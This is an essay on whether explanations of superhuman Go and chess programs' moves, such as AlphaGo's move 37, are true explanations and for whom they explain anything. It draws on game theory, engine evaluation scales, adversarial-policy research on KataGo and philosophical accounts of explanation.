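# Whether explanations of superhuman game-playing moves are true explanations, and for whom

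## Two questions in "why that move?"

A game-playing program is superhuman when it reliably beats the best human players. Programs reached that level first in chess and then, in 2016, in Go, which is harder for computers. Professionals, teachers and amateurs now study with such programs every day. They often see moves they would not have found and ask why those moves are good, and somebody usually has an answer. Philosophers have long disputed what makes an answer to a why-question an explanation. Board games are an odd test case for that dispute because the people who explain the moves are weaker players than the program that made them, even though the rules are complete and the result is always clear.

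### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, Black first, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, and won four. AlphaGo played Black in the second game. With move 36, Lee put a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo answered at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line closer to the centre.

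Players call this a shoulder hit. It is usually played against a stone on the third line. White pushes along underneath and gets two rows of territory at the edge, Black gets a wall facing the centre, and the trade is acceptable to both. When Black plays it on the fifth line, White gets three rows, which conventional teaching held was too much.

*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* recounts that Michael Redmond, the English-language commentator and a professional of the top rank (9-dan), at first thought the move had been transmitted wrongly. He put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it to where he thought it belonged. Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo* quotes a remark from that night: "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move." In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a Go forum thread started by emeraldemon, one member passed on a second-hand report that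 Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed. Lee thought for nearly fifteen minutes before he replied. He lost, and American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that he told the press he was "speechless" and had never felt ahead.

After the match Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. In a piece for Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, traced the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo had begun its training by learning to predict the moves in some 160,000 games between strong amateurs, and the estimate presumably comes from that stage. It measures how rare the move is rather than how good, since most moves that a strong player would choose once in 10,000 times are bad. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, concedes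 in the same piece that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won.

Within a day, *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016) offered a reason based on the stones on the board. It said that the shoulder hit made two strange earlier moves, 15 and 29, work together, and that Black even ended up with ten points of territory there. In the Google Arts & Culture piece, Hassabis called the move critical to the win and decisive in the game. Ten years after the match, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) again called it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

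Stronger programs support the more modest verdict that P10 (move 37) was a very good move but is hard to call decisive. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a later Go program, whose preferred line was one other exchange and then the same point. But KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes around move 37. KataGo rates Lee's reply as the best available, and it finds other moves for Black that are about equally good.

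### How the program chooses

AlphaGo and KataGo choose moves in broadly the same way, which KataGo's creator explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with many numbers that are adjusted during training. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which is high for plausible moves and close to zero for nearly all others. The value is an estimate of how likely each player is to win from that position. AlphaGo used a separate network for each output. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, the policy network reduces the number of moves to consider and the value network predicts the chance of a win.

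Search combines the policy and the value estimate. The program takes a promising move from the policy, makes it on an internal copy of the board, and runs the network on the resulting position. This gives a value estimate for the new position and a policy for the opponent's replies. The program then tries the most likely replies in the same way, then the answers to those, building a branching record called the search tree. Estimates from deeper in the tree correct the ones nearer the start. Suppose a move first gives Black an estimated 65 percent chance of winning, but the search then finds a reply that leaves Black with only 40 percent. The estimate for the move falls, and the program spends more of its remaining search on other moves, using a formula that balances moves with good results so far against moves it has barely tried. When time runs out, it plays the move best supported by the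 search.

Search also changes the network. During training, the program plays an enormous number of games against itself, searching at every turn, and the training procedure adjusts the network to predict what the search chose and who won. Over many rounds, the network's first guess comes to include much of what earlier searches had to work out.

The user sees almost none of this. The screen shows a suggested move, a number such as 58 percent for Black or a lead of a point and a half, and a principal variation, which is the line of play the program currently rates best for both sides. After P10, that line starts with P11, Lee's actual reply. The number is a guess. Wu says that if the program had solved the position, it would show a definite result, so 70 percent reflects the program's uncertainty.

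### A fact about the game and a fact about the program

Someone who asks "Why did AlphaGo play P10?" may want to know why the move is good or why the program chose it. The answer to the first question is about Go, and covers how the stone affects White's prospects on the right side, which replies fail, and what Black gets in return for the territory. That answer would be the same if the stone had been placed there by accident. The answer to the second question lies in the program's policy, estimates and search, and the training behind them.

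Move 37 shows how different the reason a move is good can be from the reason a program chose it. A recent KataGo network gives the move, P10, about a quarter of its policy probability before any search. AlphaGo's model of human play gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000, so AlphaGo can't have chosen it by imitating people, and its search and value estimates must have led it there. The two programs seem to arrive at P10 in quite different ways, but whatever makes it a good move is the same for both.

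An explanation can also answer one question truly and get the other wrong. The example that follows is invented, but it builds on a real weakness. A group of stones in Go is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Some eyes are false, meaning that the opponent can eventually break them, and a rule of thumb about the neighbouring points distinguishes the two kinds. Wu explains that the rule fails for groups that form a closed loop, whose eyes can look false even though the opponent cannot break them. Neural networks misjudge such groups because they rely on the ordinary pattern. Extra training examples have fixed most of these errors, but not all.

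Suppose a program plays Black against a big white group of this looping kind. The group cannot be killed, but the program's value estimate counts it as dead. The program takes the largest point left on the board, which is in a corner.

The corner is the right move because White's group is beyond attack, so another black stone near it would gain nothing. The program chose the corner because it evaluated the group as already captured, which would also make another move there unnecessary. A commentator who says the corner is biggest because the centre is settled answers the first question correctly, but if she adds that the program had worked out that White was alive, she answers the second one wrongly. An engineer who traced the choice to the miscount would be right about the program, but anyone who took his report as a reason to play in the corner would learn something false about Go. The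 mistake does no harm on this turn, but it may well lose the program the game ten moves later.

The first question also assumes that the move is good. In game four, AlphaGo answered Lee's move 78 badly. Its estimated chance of winning was about 70 percent at the time and didn't collapse until around move 87. There is an answer to why AlphaGo played move 79, but not to why the move was good.

Sometimes a question that seems to be about Go turns out to be about the program. Late in the second game, AlphaGo's 167th move seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, so commentators took it for a blatant mistake. AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and ignores the margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. This explains why it gives points away, but whether move 167 was safe is still a question about the board.

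Hassabis's later account of move 37 conflates the two questions. The stone's usefulness a hundred moves later is a fact about the game, but he infers from it "incredible foresight", which is a claim about AlphaGo. The inference is weak because Lee could have steered the game elsewhere at dozens of points, no program can read a hundred moves of Go exhaustively, and a stone that faces the centre has a fair chance of mattering in a later fight whoever played it. A more cautious reading is that AlphaGo rated positions of that general kind highly, without having worked out a particular use for the stone in advance.

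### Explaining and giving grounds

An explanation has a thing explained (the *explanandum*) and something that explains it (the *explanans*). In the first question the thing explained is that P10 is a good move, and in the second it is that AlphaGo chose P10. What explains one need not explain the other, as the corner example shows.

People also offer a reason to believe a claim in place of an explanation. A falling barometer is an excellent reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm. "KataGo gives Black 58 percent" seems to work the same way. KataGo generally judges positions better than the best human players do, except for looping groups and a few other rare shapes, so its estimate is usually strong evidence. But the estimate doesn't show what about the position favours Black. In the second game, by Hassabis's account, AlphaGo's estimate favoured AlphaGo from about the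 midpoint, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. If the broadcast had included that estimate, the audience would have had good grounds to think AlphaGo was winning without knowing why.

Kierulf's remark about moves 15 and 29 has the right form for an explanation, since it says what the stone at P10 accomplishes. But the grounds for it were thin, because it was one reading of a game that had ended only hours before. If those two moves would have worked just as well without P10, the remark explains nothing, however satisfying it sounds. To find out, someone would have to remove the stone and check whether the two moves still work as well.

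Many comments about a move give some reason to believe it is good and some explanation of why it is. In emeraldemon's thread, another member answered the report of laughter by bringing up Takemiya, a 9-dan professional who would let his opponents have fourth-line territory when he was building a huge centre. The member thought Takemiya would approve of the shoulder hit. A great player's approval is a reason to believe the move is good. The mention of a huge centre begins to explain why, because it names a condition under which giving up three rows at the edge is a fair exchange. A listener who only wanted to know whether to trust the move could stop at the approval, but someone who hoped to play such a move herself would need a true explanation.

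### "For whom" has two senses

In the first sense, whether a true statement explains a move depends on the listener. Redmond could see at once what was strange about move 37 from the description "a shoulder hit on the fifth line", but a newcomer would learn nothing from it until someone had explained the lines.

The second question concerns the player who has to use the move. P10 was good for AlphaGo, which could handle whatever came next. An amateur who copies it has to judge finely what the wall is worth over fifty or more moves, and may do worse with it than with a more ordinary move. The same goes for openings. Since 2016 amateurs have dropped whole families of opening sequences because programs rate them slightly lower, although so small a difference rarely decides an amateur game. Many of the players who dropped these sequences could not say what is wrong with them.

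The two senses vary independently, because the person hearing the explanation can be different from the player the move is good for. A teacher can explain to a beginner, in words the beginner follows, why P10 is good for a professional and why the beginner should not play it. The second sense stops mattering only when both sides play perfectly, because the result of a position then no longer depends on anybody's skill.

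## What makes it true that a move is good

### Perfect play

If neither player made a mistake, each position would always lead to the same result. Game theorists call this result the position's game-theoretic value. The rules alone determine it, so it exists even when nobody knows it. On the strictest account, a good move is one that preserves this value.

The method for finding this value is backward induction, which starts from finished games and goes back one move at a time. In chess, count a win for White as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A finished game has the value of its result. For any other position s, look at every position s′ that one legal move can produce:

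v(s) = the maximum of v(s′) if White is to move

v(s) = the minimum of v(s′) if Black is to move

Suppose White has three moves, and Black has two replies to each. If White moves the queen, one reply loses for Black and the other wins, so the values for White are 1 and 0, and Black picks 0. If White moves the rook, one reply draws and the other loses, which gives 0.5 and 1, and Black picks 0.5. If White pushes a pawn, both replies draw. White therefore chooses among 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the position is worth 0.5. The queen move is a mistake because it turns a draw into a loss. The rook and pawn moves are equally good. The rook move gives Black a chance to go wrong, but that doesn't raise its value, because the values assume that Black plays perfectly.

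The value of a position already assumes the best move, so the player to move can only keep that value or lower it. Chess has only three values, which are a win, a draw and a loss. When a program rates one move 0.4 pawns above another, that number can't be the difference between them under perfect play. The difference is zero if both moves draw, and half a point if one draws and the other loses.

Players can grade winning moves further by counting the moves to checkmate, but that doesn't separate drawing moves, which may make up a large part of chess. According to the documentation of Stockfish, a free program that has dominated recent computer championships, top programs draw nearly all their games against each other from the starting position. This suggests that perfect chess is a draw, although a complete proof is far out of reach. If it is a draw, many openings that masters rank carefully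 are exactly equal.

Go has equally coarse values if only winning counts. To compensate for moving second, White receives points called komi, usually 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point rules out ties, which are possible with a whole-number komi. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, point out that an all-knowing network would output only win probabilities of 0, 50 or 100 percent.

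But a game of Go also ends with a score, and backward induction works on scores too. In a tree of the same shape, with Black to move, the numbers can be Black's final lead after komi. The first move allows +10 or −3, the second +9 or +2, and the third +1 whatever White does. White picks the lower number each time, which leaves −3, +2 and +1. The second and third moves both win, but under perfect play the second is better by exactly one point.

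Researchers have solved Go only on boards of up to 30 intersections, where the solution gives the best available score after each opening move. On the 5-by-5 board, Black can take the whole board, so a fair game would need a komi of 25. On the full-size board, the score lead that KataGo displays is an estimate, as is its win probability.

The finer grading also depends on treating the margin of victory as part of the aim. If AlphaGo's 167th move in the second game against Lee gave away points but kept the win, it was a mistake only by score. The effect of a point on win probability also varies during a game. In an example from *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020), a one-point loss shifts the win probability by 5 percentage points early in a game and by 50 late in one.

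### Whose games the numbers describe

A grandmaster who calls one drawing move much stronger than another need not be confused about backward induction. She may mean that it will score better against real opponents, which is a claim about a different quantity:

v(s) = E[result | s, players]

E is the expected, or average, result when particular players continue from s under stated conditions, such as the time on their clocks. If both players are perfect, E equals the game-theoretic value. Otherwise it can be any number from 0 to 1, so "slightly better" makes sense again, but the statement is incomplete unless the players are specified.

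For KataGo, the players are copies of KataGo, because its value output learned to predict who wins its games against itself. The method comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play alone, so AlphaZero's values also refer to its own games.

The estimate matches a frequency only loosely, however, because exact positions hardly ever recur after the opening. In a 2018 Go forum thread, a member called dfan explained that a won game pulls the network's output towards 1 and a lost game pulls it towards 0, so if positions of a certain kind win two games in three, the output settles near two thirds. That figure is a frequency over similar positions. Another member, moha, added that if the program played a single position out many times, it would probably win nearly all the games or nearly none. In the opening post, *On the accuracy of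 winrates*, Spight had complained that a 60 percent estimate doesn't mean 6,000 wins in 10,000 games under any known conditions. Training does aim at a definite quantity, but Spight is right that a user can't simply read the estimate as a forecast for the position in front of her.

Stockfish's evaluations once measured material, with +1.00 equal to an extra pawn. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, +1.00 has meant a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The developers specify that the data come from games between copies of Stockfish, each with one minute on the clock plus 0.6 seconds per move. At 0.00, both sides have the same small chance of winning, and almost every game is a draw.

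The developers refit the scale as the program improves. On 1 September 2026 they did so with about two million recent games, in a change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). A position that had read +0.78 would now read about +1.00, although the program played exactly as before. For positions with about a quarter of the material gone, the new curve is close to

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.2))

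where x is the number on the screen. The chance of winning is about 0.7 percent at 0.00, 5 percent at +0.40, 27 percent at +0.80 and 73 percent at +1.20. So "better by 0.4 pawns" can mean four extra wins in a hundred games when the position is level, or 46 when one side is already close to +1.00. Either way it is a claim about Stockfish playing itself.

In human games, the expected score rises more slowly with the engine's evaluation. The chess site Lichess uses a formula, quoted by a user in the forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, that converts +1.00 to 59 percent. On Stockfish's scale, +1.00 means a win in half the games and a draw in nearly all the others, for an average score of about 75 percent. Some of the gap may come from changes to the unit since Lichess fitted its formula, but people also lose their advantages more often than Stockfish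 does.

A few of Stockfish's readings are based on exact values from a tablebase, a database that holds the exact value of every position with few pieces left. When the search finds a forced route to a tablebase win, the display shows 200 minus 0.01 for each half-move needed to reach the tablebase position. A reading of +199.50 therefore means a forced win, with the tablebase position 25 moves away. A reading of +1.50 appears in the same place on the screen but is a forecast.

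### Two drawing moves

Suppose White can choose between moves A and B, and both draw with perfect play. Move A is hard for Black to answer, and Black errs and loses 40 percent of the time. If Black doesn't err, White has to find three "only moves" (moves where every alternative loses) to draw. After move B, Black errs and loses 5 percent of the time, but White has no difficult moves to find.

B scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. For A, let p be the chance that White finds each of the three moves. White then finds all of them with probability p³, and A scores

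0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × p³ × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.3p³

A player who always finds the moves scores 0.70 with A. A player who finds each of them 80 percent of the time scores 0.554 with A, which is still better than B. At 60 percent, A scores 0.465 and B is the better move. A and B are equally good for a player who finds each move about 75 percent of the time.

The opponent matters as well. If Black never errs, A scores 0.5p³ and B scores 0.5, so A can at best equal B. Whether A is better than B has a precise answer only once the players are specified, but both moves draw with perfect play regardless of who is playing.

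Judging moves by their expected results also favours some that a teacher would reject. Suppose a trap loses by force to one reply, which this particular opponent finds one time in twenty, and wins against anything else. Its expected score is 0.95, far more than that of A or B, but judged by perfect play it is a blunder. Players say that such a move is bad but will probably work, and both can be true. A teacher might also tell the 60 percent player to choose A anyway, because p describes her current ability, and she may get better at finding only moves by having to look for them.

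In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of move depends on the player, using programs in place of people. Their strong player was a small version of Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Their weak player was a version of Maia, which imitates human play, trained on games by roughly the bottom fifth of Lichess players. Each side was a team of one strong and one weak program. Before every move, a coin toss decided which teammate would play, and the two could not consult. A move that only a strong player can follow up is a liability on such a team, because half the time Maia has to make the team's next move.

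Three programs were built to replace Leela as the strong teammate. One, the expector, looked two half-moves ahead, averaged over who might be making those moves, and picked the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Its team scored 66 percent against a team led by Leela, yet the expector scored only 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. A second program, Maia with a search added, did best in a variant where the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses the move. Its team scored 60 percent in that variant, but the program scored only 0.5 percent on its own against Leela.

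A strong program estimated that the expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, slightly more than the 1.16 lost by Leela's. But the expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move while Leela's partner lost 4.21, which more than made up the difference. Part of that gap arose because the expector's moves led the opposing Maia into errors. Weaker play alone did not help, since Maia did not succeed when it took the strong teammate's place.

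The percentages may not carry over to human players, because Maia only imitates people and the expector had a model of its exact partner, which no teacher has of a pupil. Still, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described doing something similar. When he names the piece for a weaker partner to move, he often has in mind a move he knows is second-best because it suits the partner.

### Confident errors

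Strong programs can evaluate the same game differently. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used KataGo and Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, to try to produce balanced games, with each program playing against itself. They set a whole-number komi, and a person selected the program's preferred moves after long analysis. KataGo reliably produced draws, but Leela Zero had trouble doing so. KataGo's analysis put the score far from level in games that Leela Zero's network rated as balanced, and Leela Zero rated KataGo's games as unbalanced.

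Egri-Nagy and Törmänen side with KataGo because it reliably beats Leela Zero. That is good evidence that KataGo is right more often, but it doesn't show which program is right about any single position. The two estimates can't both be right as claims about perfect play, but they may not conflict if each is a forecast of the program's own self-play.

Small differences between moves deserve particular caution. Spight compared two analyses of one game by the Go program Elf, one with about twice as much search, and found that the estimates differed by three percentage points or more in 11 of 137 positions. The forum post *On winrate estimates, territory estimates, margins of error, and the last play* treats a move rated 10 percentage points below the program's top choice as almost certainly a mistake, but says a gap of 2 points gives little assurance that the move is a mistake. It puts Elf's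 margin of error at about 4 points, which it calls an educated guess.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exposed much larger errors by training an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones. Neural networks misjudge such looping groups, so KataGo treats the ring as safe and fails to rescue it, and the adversary captures it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits per move, where a visit is one pass through the search tree. With 4,096 visits, it lost 97 percent of 1,000 games to the adversary. With ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. A Go expert on the team then learned the method from the game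 records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023. After further training, the adversary began to win again. Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences: nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different neural network design from KataGo's. New adversaries beat all of these systems in a large share of games. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, adds a result for the December 2023 network with deeper search.

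| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
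| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made the attacks harder but did not stop them. Most of the new adversaries exploited variants of the original weakness. One exploited a different weakness and beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, though it did less well against deeper search. These figures, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, appear to be the latest measurements.

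In the games it lost, KataGo's estimate of its own chances was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive capture. For much of that time, KataGo may in fact have been winning under perfect play, since it still had chances to save its stones. But a won position becomes lost only when the winning player makes a move that lowers its exact value. KataGo must have made such a move in these games, and its estimate often stayed high afterward until the capture was imminent.

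The same estimate may have been a fair forecast for a game between KataGo and a copy of itself, because the copy would have had the same blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the blind spot. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions that would correct it.

The adversaries searched for these positions, which seldom occur in ordinary games. Professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

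The adversary's moves show how far the two measures of a good move can diverge. Many are poor by any ordinary standard, and amateurs beat the program that plays them. Yet the same style of play has an expected result of 0.97 against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

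## The view that the search tree is the explanation

A move that wins under perfect play wins because every reply to it loses. Each reply loses because the winner has an answer to which every further reply also loses, and so on until the game ends. On one view, the complete record of these moves and replies is the whole reason the move is good, even if nobody could read it. The record has to run to the end of the game, whereas a program's own search usually stops earlier and estimates the value of the positions where it stops.

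A rook sacrifice that wins when Black's king has no shelter can fail in another position where the king has just as little, because Black has one awkward defence. A teacher who says the sacrifice wins because the king has no shelter has not ruled out such a defence. Only the moves show whether one exists. If the tree leaves out one of Black's replies, the sacrifice might fail against that reply, but a complete tree establishes the result without any comment about the king.

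### A deduction from the rules

The view closely resembles one in the philosophy of science. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat an explanation as a deduction from general laws and particular facts. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. The mercury then rises because it warms and expands more than the glass did. The laws of heat and expansion, together with the facts about this thermometer, entail both the drop and the rise.

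Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement of what happened must follow logically from the explaining statements. Those statements must include a general law that the deduction needs, be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation, and be true.

In chess the rules can serve as the laws and the position on the board as the particular facts. The deduction is backward induction, which repeats one step for the winner's turns and another for the loser's. The value of a position is a mathematical fact that no experiment could overturn, so anyone who applies the model to games has to drop the condition about testing and keep the others.

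The requirement that an explanation be true applies easily to game moves. Hempel and Oppenheim required the explaining statements to be true, not just strongly supported by the evidence. Otherwise an account could be a correct explanation for years and stop being one when new evidence turned up, and they thought it more natural to say that it had never been correct. A grandmaster may write that a sacrifice wins because every defence fails, and the note may stand for 30 years until a program finds a defence that works. The note was reasonable all that time, but it never explained a win, because the sacrifice didn't force one.

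Hempel and Oppenheim's model has an odd consequence in chess, though. The rules and a diagram of the position already entail whether a move wins, so under the model they would be enough to explain it. But they wouldn't satisfy anyone who asked why the move wins. The premises fit on a few pages and the deduction is far longer, so the tree view has to go beyond the model and make the deduction itself part of the explanation.

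### What a commentator conveys

No commentator recites a complete search tree, but Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, offers an account of how a short remark can still explain. He proposes that each event has an *ideal explanatory text*, which contains every link in the chain of causes, the mechanisms at work, and the derivation of every law involved. Nobody could write such a text down, and some might be infinitely long. A real explanation succeeds to the degree that it gives correct information about the text. Someone who hears that a Geiger counter is clicking because of uranium in a nearby rock learns one central feature of the text for that event, and a physics textbook supplies far more.

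For a game, the complete tree looks like a ready-made ideal text. "Black's queen has no safe square" gives information about the tree because it implies that Black loses the queen in every line where it moves. "After the check, Black's king has to go to the corner" rules out other lines, and a full variation adds more detail. On Railton's account, it doesn't matter whether the speaker could have known that the remark was right. Kierulf's comment on move 37 explains something if the lines confirm it, even if he had little basis for it. In *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, Lloyd and Anderson (1993) report that the philosopher Wesley Salmon valued Railton's idea because he thought that accounts based purely on context and audience leave out objective relevance.

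Almost any true statement about the text counts as at least slightly explanatory. Railton admits that even a statement about its length, such as that it has more than a hundred words, would count, though he ranks such statements lowest. The statement "This win takes a very long time" explains about as little.

His ideal text also covers every level of description, not just moves and replies, and he allows statistical statements to help explain processes that involve no chance. A gas settles into equilibrium because nearly all the states it could have started from lead there, and saying so reveals something about the process. "White's attack breaks through in nearly every line" could reveal something similar about a chess position, although it wouldn't prove that the attack wins, since one good defence is enough to save Black. If such facts belong in the ideal text for a move, the bare tree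 is only part of that text.

### How many lines a proof needs

To prove a win, the tree needs only one move for the winner at each turn, but it needs every reply for the loser. In a mate in five, White makes five moves and Black makes four replies. If Black has b legal replies each time, the number of lines is

b × b × b × b = b⁴

If Black has three replies each time, the tree has 81 lines. With 35 replies, roughly the average number of legal moves in a chess position, it has 1,500,625. If the tree also had to include every alternative for White, it would have 35⁹ lines, or about 79 trillion.

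| Winner's moves | Replies to cover | Lines at 3 replies each | Lines at 35 replies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 35 |
| 5 | 4 | 81 | 1,500,625 |
| 10 | 9 | 19,683 | 7.9 × 10¹³ |
| 40 | 39 | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁰ |

Different move orders often reach the same position, so a record that stores each position once can be much shorter than the full tree. Other claims need more than one tree. Showing that a move is the only one that wins also requires proof that each alternative fails to win. Proving a draw requires one tree showing that White can avoid losing whatever Black plays, and another showing that Black can avoid losing whatever White plays.

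Checks and threats reduce the number of lines a teacher has to show. A player in check often has only two or three legal moves. A player who faces immediate mate may have 35, but most of them do nothing to stop it, and the teacher can dismiss those in one sentence. A teacher can therefore present a mate in five with over a million legal lines as 81 lines or fewer. Hempel and Oppenheim observed that everyday explanations leave out whatever seems obvious, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it went into hot tea. A club player can supply the missing chess lines herself, so she still has the complete explanation.

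*You CAN understand the engine*, a Lichess discussion, opens with the claim that anyone who follows a program's lines far enough will find the exact reason for a strange move, usually a forced gain of material. Another member offered a test position in which White's queen attacks a rook in the corner, but the program recommends moving a knight to c3 instead of taking the rook. If the queen takes the rook, Black's bishop moves out from between the two queens and gives check. White has five legal replies, and Black can take the queen after any of them. With the knight on c3, the bishop's check is blocked, so White really threatens to take the rook.

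Five lines fully explain why White loses the queen by taking the rook, but not why the knight move is best. One member's program rated a bishop check higher, and after about 20 moves of its best play for both sides it still hadn't found a forced win of a large amount of material. Another member objected that many lines are too deep for a person to go through. The opening post is right about the rook capture, but the discussion left the choice between the knight move and the bishop check unexplained.

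Almost all quiet moves, which make no immediate threat, leave the opponent dozens of reasonable replies, and their benefits may come 30 or 40 moves later. Move 37 is an extreme case, because White had more than 300 legal replies. Even if White had only two replies worth considering at each of the next hundred turns, a proof that the move works would have 2¹⁰⁰ lines, or about 10³⁰.

### Trees that people have completed

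A complete proof exists for some games. Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that checkers is a draw with perfect play. The game has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The team worked backward from finished games to build a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and forward from the start until the lines of play reached positions in the database. They didn't need the value of every position, because the proof has to consider only one move at each turn for the side holding the draw. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reported that the proof was freely available for others to verify.

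Strong players had long expected a draw, based on experience. The proof made that result certain, but nobody has turned the proof into a short reason why neither side can win.

In chess, tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, setting aside the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. For long stretches of such wins the moves seem aimless, and strong players have been unable to say what most of them achieve. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked of a 262-move win discovered earlier that a grandmaster would handle these endings no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

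A tablebase stores values rather than a tree, but its user can rebuild any branch by looking up one position after another. This closely matches Railton's ideal. He says that scientists don't aim to write out ideal texts, only to be able, in principle, to produce any part of one, and that people understand an event to the extent that they have this ability. By that standard, anyone with a tablebase thoroughly understands the 549-move win, which is hard to believe. The case supports Railton's own concession that understanding deserves a more serious treatment than he gives it.

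### Whether length matters

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. The paper is about neural networks, such as one that assesses breast tissue in mammograms, but by that reasoning the 549-move win could be explained even if nobody understands it. Suppose we explain why a steel bearing moved across a table by saying that someone brought a magnet near it and that magnets attract ferrous metals. A physicist can replace that law with several more detailed ones about forces, and add measurements of friction and distance. The new explanation is longer and harder to understand, but the movement of the bearing still follows from it. Complexity reduces understanding, which depends on the audience as well as on the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that many unsatisfying accounts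 will then count as explanations.

Their argument applies to games with little change. A proof with 81 lines, or with 1,500,625, differs from a proof with three only in length. Every line applies the same rules, so a proof remains a proof however long it is.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants this for deductive explanations but not for every kind. On a rival account by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a theory explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's mechanics does for planets, projectiles and tides. A network with a huge number of separate weights does badly by that measure. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation that unifies little is still an explanation, though it may be a poor one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly classes accounts that treat each input to a network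 separately as valid but not good. A game tree should do better than a network on Kitcher's measure, because it has few premises and its length comes from repeating the same two steps.

Páez makes a sharper objection in *Axe the X in XAI*. If an explanation is whatever produced a result, known or unknown, then every result trivially has one. But he argues that neural networks often have no explanation in the sense of a true account that somebody can give. He adds that a list of a network's weights can't serve as a law, because Hempel refused to count a finite list of particular facts as one. This second criticism doesn't apply to the rules of chess, since they cover every possible position.

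The choice between the two senses of "explanation" matters for games. Anyone with a tablebase can produce and check a true account of the 549-move win. For move 37, we know mathematically that some tree settles its value, but nobody can produce that tree. Someone who says the tree explains move 37 is therefore using "explains" in the sense that Páez calls trivial.

### Checking every case

Mathematicians have argued about proofs of this kind since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ in colour. They showed that any map needing five colours must contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked, one arrangement at a time, that none of them could occur in a smallest map needing five colours.

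Many mathematicians accepted the result but complained that it showed them that four colours are enough, but not why. Later proofs cut the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 a computer formally verified an entire proof. These advances made the theorem more certain but did not answer the complaint. The complaint is stronger for a long tablebase win, because Appel and Haken at least had a general argument for why their list of cases was complete.

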